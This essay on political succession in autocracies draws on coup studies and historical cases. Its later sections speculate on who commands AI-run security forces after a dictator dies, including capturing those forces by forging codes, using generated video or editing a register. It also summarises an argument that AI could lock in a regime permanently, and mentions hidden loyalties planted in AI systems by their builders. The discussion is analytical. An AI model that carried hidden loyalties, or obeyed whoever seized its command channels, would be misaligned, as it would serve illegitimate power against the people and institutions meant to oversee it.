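A ruler who names an heir to settle the succession gives him a motive for a coup and the means to carry one out. The heir gains power as soon as the ruler is gone, and ambitious people attach themselves to him in the meantime. The political scientist John Herz described this danger in 1952 and called it the crown-prince problem.

Not naming a successor is also risky. Supporters of an ageing ruler can't expect him to reward them after his death, so they start looking for the next patron. *Succession—The Make-or-Break Moment of Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*, published by the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes how factions gather around possible successors and fight over posts and money. It describes succession as a looming question in Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has governed for 24 years.

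The economist Gordon Tullock thought that primogeniture, which gives the throne to the eldest son, solved both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait. Suppose a king of 60 and his heir will both live to 80. A son 22 years younger will reign for 22 years if he waits and for 42 if he seizes the throne now. If he cares only about years on the throne, a coup is worth trying when its chance of success is above 52 percent. A brother ten years younger can expect ten years if he waits and 30 if he doesn't, so for him the threshold is only 33 percent.

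These age gaps are close to the real averages that Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, found among 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Domestic opponents deposed 16 percent of monarchs under primogeniture, 49 percent where an elite elected the king and 57 percent where brothers inherited. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) found that the natural death of a monarch substantially raised the risk of civil war, and that hereditary succession reduced this effect. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers had a military advantage, because they produced adult kings who were readier for battle.

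Most modern dictators are not monarchs, but some still pass power to a son. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (Brownlee, 2007) covers 258 rulers who were not monarchs and finds that elites accepted the son where no party had ever chosen a ruler. Where the ruler had risen through a party, his successor usually did too.

Some dictators write the succession into the constitution. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies that designate the vice-president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. The vice-president controls enough money and posts to deter rivals, which an heir without a power base cannot do. Frantz and Stein, in *Countering Coups*, found fewer coup attempts where succession rules exist, because some members of the elite gain more by waiting than by plotting.

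Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, doubts that succession rules themselves reduce coups. He estimated the risk of a coup in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when the risk was high. If only secure rulers dare to appoint a successor, countries with successors will have fewer coups even if successors prevent none. Frantz and Stein used a statistical method meant to correct for this, so the dispute is unresolved. The European evidence is somewhat stronger, since most kings inherited their succession law rather than choosing it.

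Sharman also stresses that naming one heir disappoints everyone else. He thinks Robert Mugabe's choice of his wife, Grace, as his successor triggered the 2017 coup in Zimbabwe. Mexico's presidents avoided this by appearing to consider three or four ministers until late in their term. The party then rallied behind the president's choice before the others could organise, and power changed hands peacefully 11 times.

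Handing over power early is no safer. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 in favour of his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept control of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev took over the council and arrested Nazarbayev's ally Karim Massimov, a former intelligence chief. The case fits Karibayeva's argument in *Ungrateful Successors* (2025) that successors find a politically active predecessor inconvenient but turn on him only when their own legitimacy is in crisis.

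### Who commands the machines next

No dictatorship has an automated force that could decide a succession, so what follows is hypothetical. Suppose a 74-year-old ruler has replaced most of his guards and security police with machines, and then has a fatal stroke.

If a ruler's AI systems obey only him, and recognise him by his face, his voice and a secret code, nobody else is authorised to give them orders when he dies. They may stop working, or keep arresting people from a list that nobody can update. Whoever finds the body has a strong reason to hide the death, because a stolen code and a generated video might let them govern in his name.

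When China's first emperor died on a journey in 210 BC, the official Zhao Gao helped conceal the death and forge an order for the eldest son to kill himself. The son obeyed, and a younger brother took the throne. If officials tried to hide a ruler's death from AI-run forces and the deception failed, the outcome would depend on the engineers who can reset the machines and on any remaining human troops. Ministers who foresee this may try to take control of the ruler while he is ill but can still give orders.

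In the second version, the machines obey whoever holds the office of president. Constitutions often fail during successions, so this arrangement may be less orderly than it seems. When Saparmurat Niyazov of Turkmenistan died in December 2006, the speaker of parliament should have become acting president. Prosecutors opened a criminal case against the speaker the same day, and a deputy prime minister took over.

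A contender for the presidency normally has to win over the commanders. If the guards are machines that follow the official register, he only has to get his name into it. Suppose two ministers want the job, and the payoffs are the same as in the coup examples: 10 for winning, 4 for keeping a post and −10 for a failed attempt. If both let the party decide, each has an even chance of winning and the loser keeps his post, so waiting is worth 7. Seizing the office with a human guard might succeed 60 percent of the time, which makes it worth 2. With machines, if the first to reach the register succeeds 95 percent of the time, seizing the office is worth 9. Both ministers will hurry, and the loser can no longer count on keeping his post, because the winner doesn't need him.

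The ruler could prevent this race by having the machines obey a named heir as soon as the ruler dies. But the heir could then seize power without troops, by getting a doctor or a cook to kill him.

An autocrat who rules through AI might do better to choose an heir in secret, as the Qing emperors did. From 1723 the emperor wrote his heir's name in secret and had it placed behind a plaque in the palace, and he could change it without telling anyone. A digital seal would be harder to forge than paper, and the rejected candidates would learn of the choice only once the AI systems were already obeying the heir. But the elite would still not know which successor to prepare for, and the engineers who stored the name might read or replace it.

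The ruler could also leave command to a council, with the machines accepting any order that four of its seven members approve. No single member could then use the machines against the others, but a deadlock would leave the machines without orders. The ruler would have to be sure that four members couldn't activate the arrangement before his death.

### Could a regime become permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove the problem of succession altogether. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean roughly AI that can do all the relevant work at least as well as people. Applied to a dictatorship, their argument runs as follows:

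1. AI systems can do all the work of running and defending a state.
2. Computers can store a detailed account of a ruler's goals, perhaps even a digital copy of his mind, and correct copying errors so that nothing is lost.
3. Engineers can build AI systems that faithfully pursue those goals, and can check them against the stored record or reset them if they begin to change.
4. The state is so dominant that no outside power can defeat it.
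5. Such a state could therefore pursue the same goals for millions of years or more, long after the ruler's death.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this would be technically feasible, but they do not predict that it will happen. Their argument applies to any institution, including one with good aims. It would require AI far more advanced than that of 2026.

The argument addresses real causes of collapse, such as officials dying and being replaced by people who want different things. But other causes remain, and even small yearly risks add up. A regime with a 4.6 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving about 15 years. An even chance of lasting a thousand years would require a yearly risk below 0.07 percent, and a million years would require less than one in a million. AI could make a regime much more durable than any in history and still leave its yearly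 risk far above these levels.

Foreign attack is the most obvious remaining risk. Venezuela and Iran both lost their rulers to foreign forces in early 2026, and neither loss had anything to do with succession. The fourth premise rules out such attacks, but no present dictatorship comes close to meeting it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the strongest powers might instead agree to set up a lasting institution together. Rival dictators would then have to trust one another with an irreversible decision. Nuclear weapons might protect a single state without such an agreement, as long as its systems never misjudged a crisis.

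The elite may also split before the system exists. Somebody has to decide whose goals it will preserve, and everyone left out loses for good. That gives them a stronger reason for a coup than an ordinary surveillance project would. They might have little time to act if AI progress is as fast as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts. Once the system is running, a hidden loyalty to one of its builders could divide it from within. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes hidden loyalties as a newly formulated threat with little empirical work behind it.

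Errors in the systems are harder to dismiss, because under the third premise the systems preserve mistakes along with everything else. Suppose the ruler's instructions put grain exports first, and a century later the climate no longer suits grain. A system that follows the instructions exactly will ruin the country, but if it reinterprets them, it has begun to change the goals it was meant to protect. Copies in different ministries could also interpret the same instruction differently.

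A ruler could reduce this danger by letting someone amend the AI's instructions. While alive, he would probably keep that power for himself, since his wishes might change. After his death, either nobody could correct the system or someone else could, and the elite would have a reason to fight over who held that power.
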